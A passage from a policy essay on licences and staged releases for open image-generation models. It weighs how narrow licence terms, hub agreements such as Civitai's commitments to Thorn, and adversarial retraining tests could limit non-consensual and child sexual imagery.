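Civitai said the new terms did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or the models derived from SDXL. The terms therefore had almost no effect on the models people most often used for sexual images. This case shows that a licence can quickly change what a large hub runs and displays, and that a developer needs to set the terms before a model becomes popular.

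The policy was also a blunt way to protect victims, because it treated a sexual picture of an invented adult the same as one of a real woman who never agreed to it. Read literally, it might even have covered drawings for a sex-education leaflet. A narrower licence could ban intimate images of real people without their consent, sexual images of children, and models made to produce either. Hubs would then know what to remove, and lawful adult artists would have less reason to ignore the terms.

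Developers could back up such a licence with direct agreements with hubs. A hub might promise to block known abusive files, test new uploads and tell the developer when people find a way around a safeguard. Civitai's voluntary commitments to Thorn offer a partial model. By January 2025 the site reported having shown users about 1.26 million warnings about their prompts since joining, and it had sent 178 reports of AI CSAM to the authorities. But an agreement with one hub wouldn't bind others, and 404 Media found likeness models deleted from Civitai on Hugging Face. Developers would do better to seek the same commitments from every large hub that hosts versions of their models.

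### Two releases compared

Suppose a small team has trained a model to draw cartoon animals and landscapes. Its images are no more realistic than those of older open models, and it can't edit photographs or make video. The team can filter its data, test the model before and after some fine-tuning, choose a clear licence and publish. Demanding a long staged release would be unreasonable, since the model adds little to what an abuser can already do.

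A large company has built an editor that turns one photograph into a realistic video and runs on a gaming computer. The editor increases both ease and realism in the area where recorded abuse has grown fastest. The company should first run it as a service, remove what it can from the data and weights, and pay outsiders to try to undo the protection by retraining. If they succeed with modest effort, the company should keep the weights private until it has stronger protection, and offer researchers supervised access in the meantime. Artists and small businesses would lose real benefits during that period, but the company can still publish the weights later.
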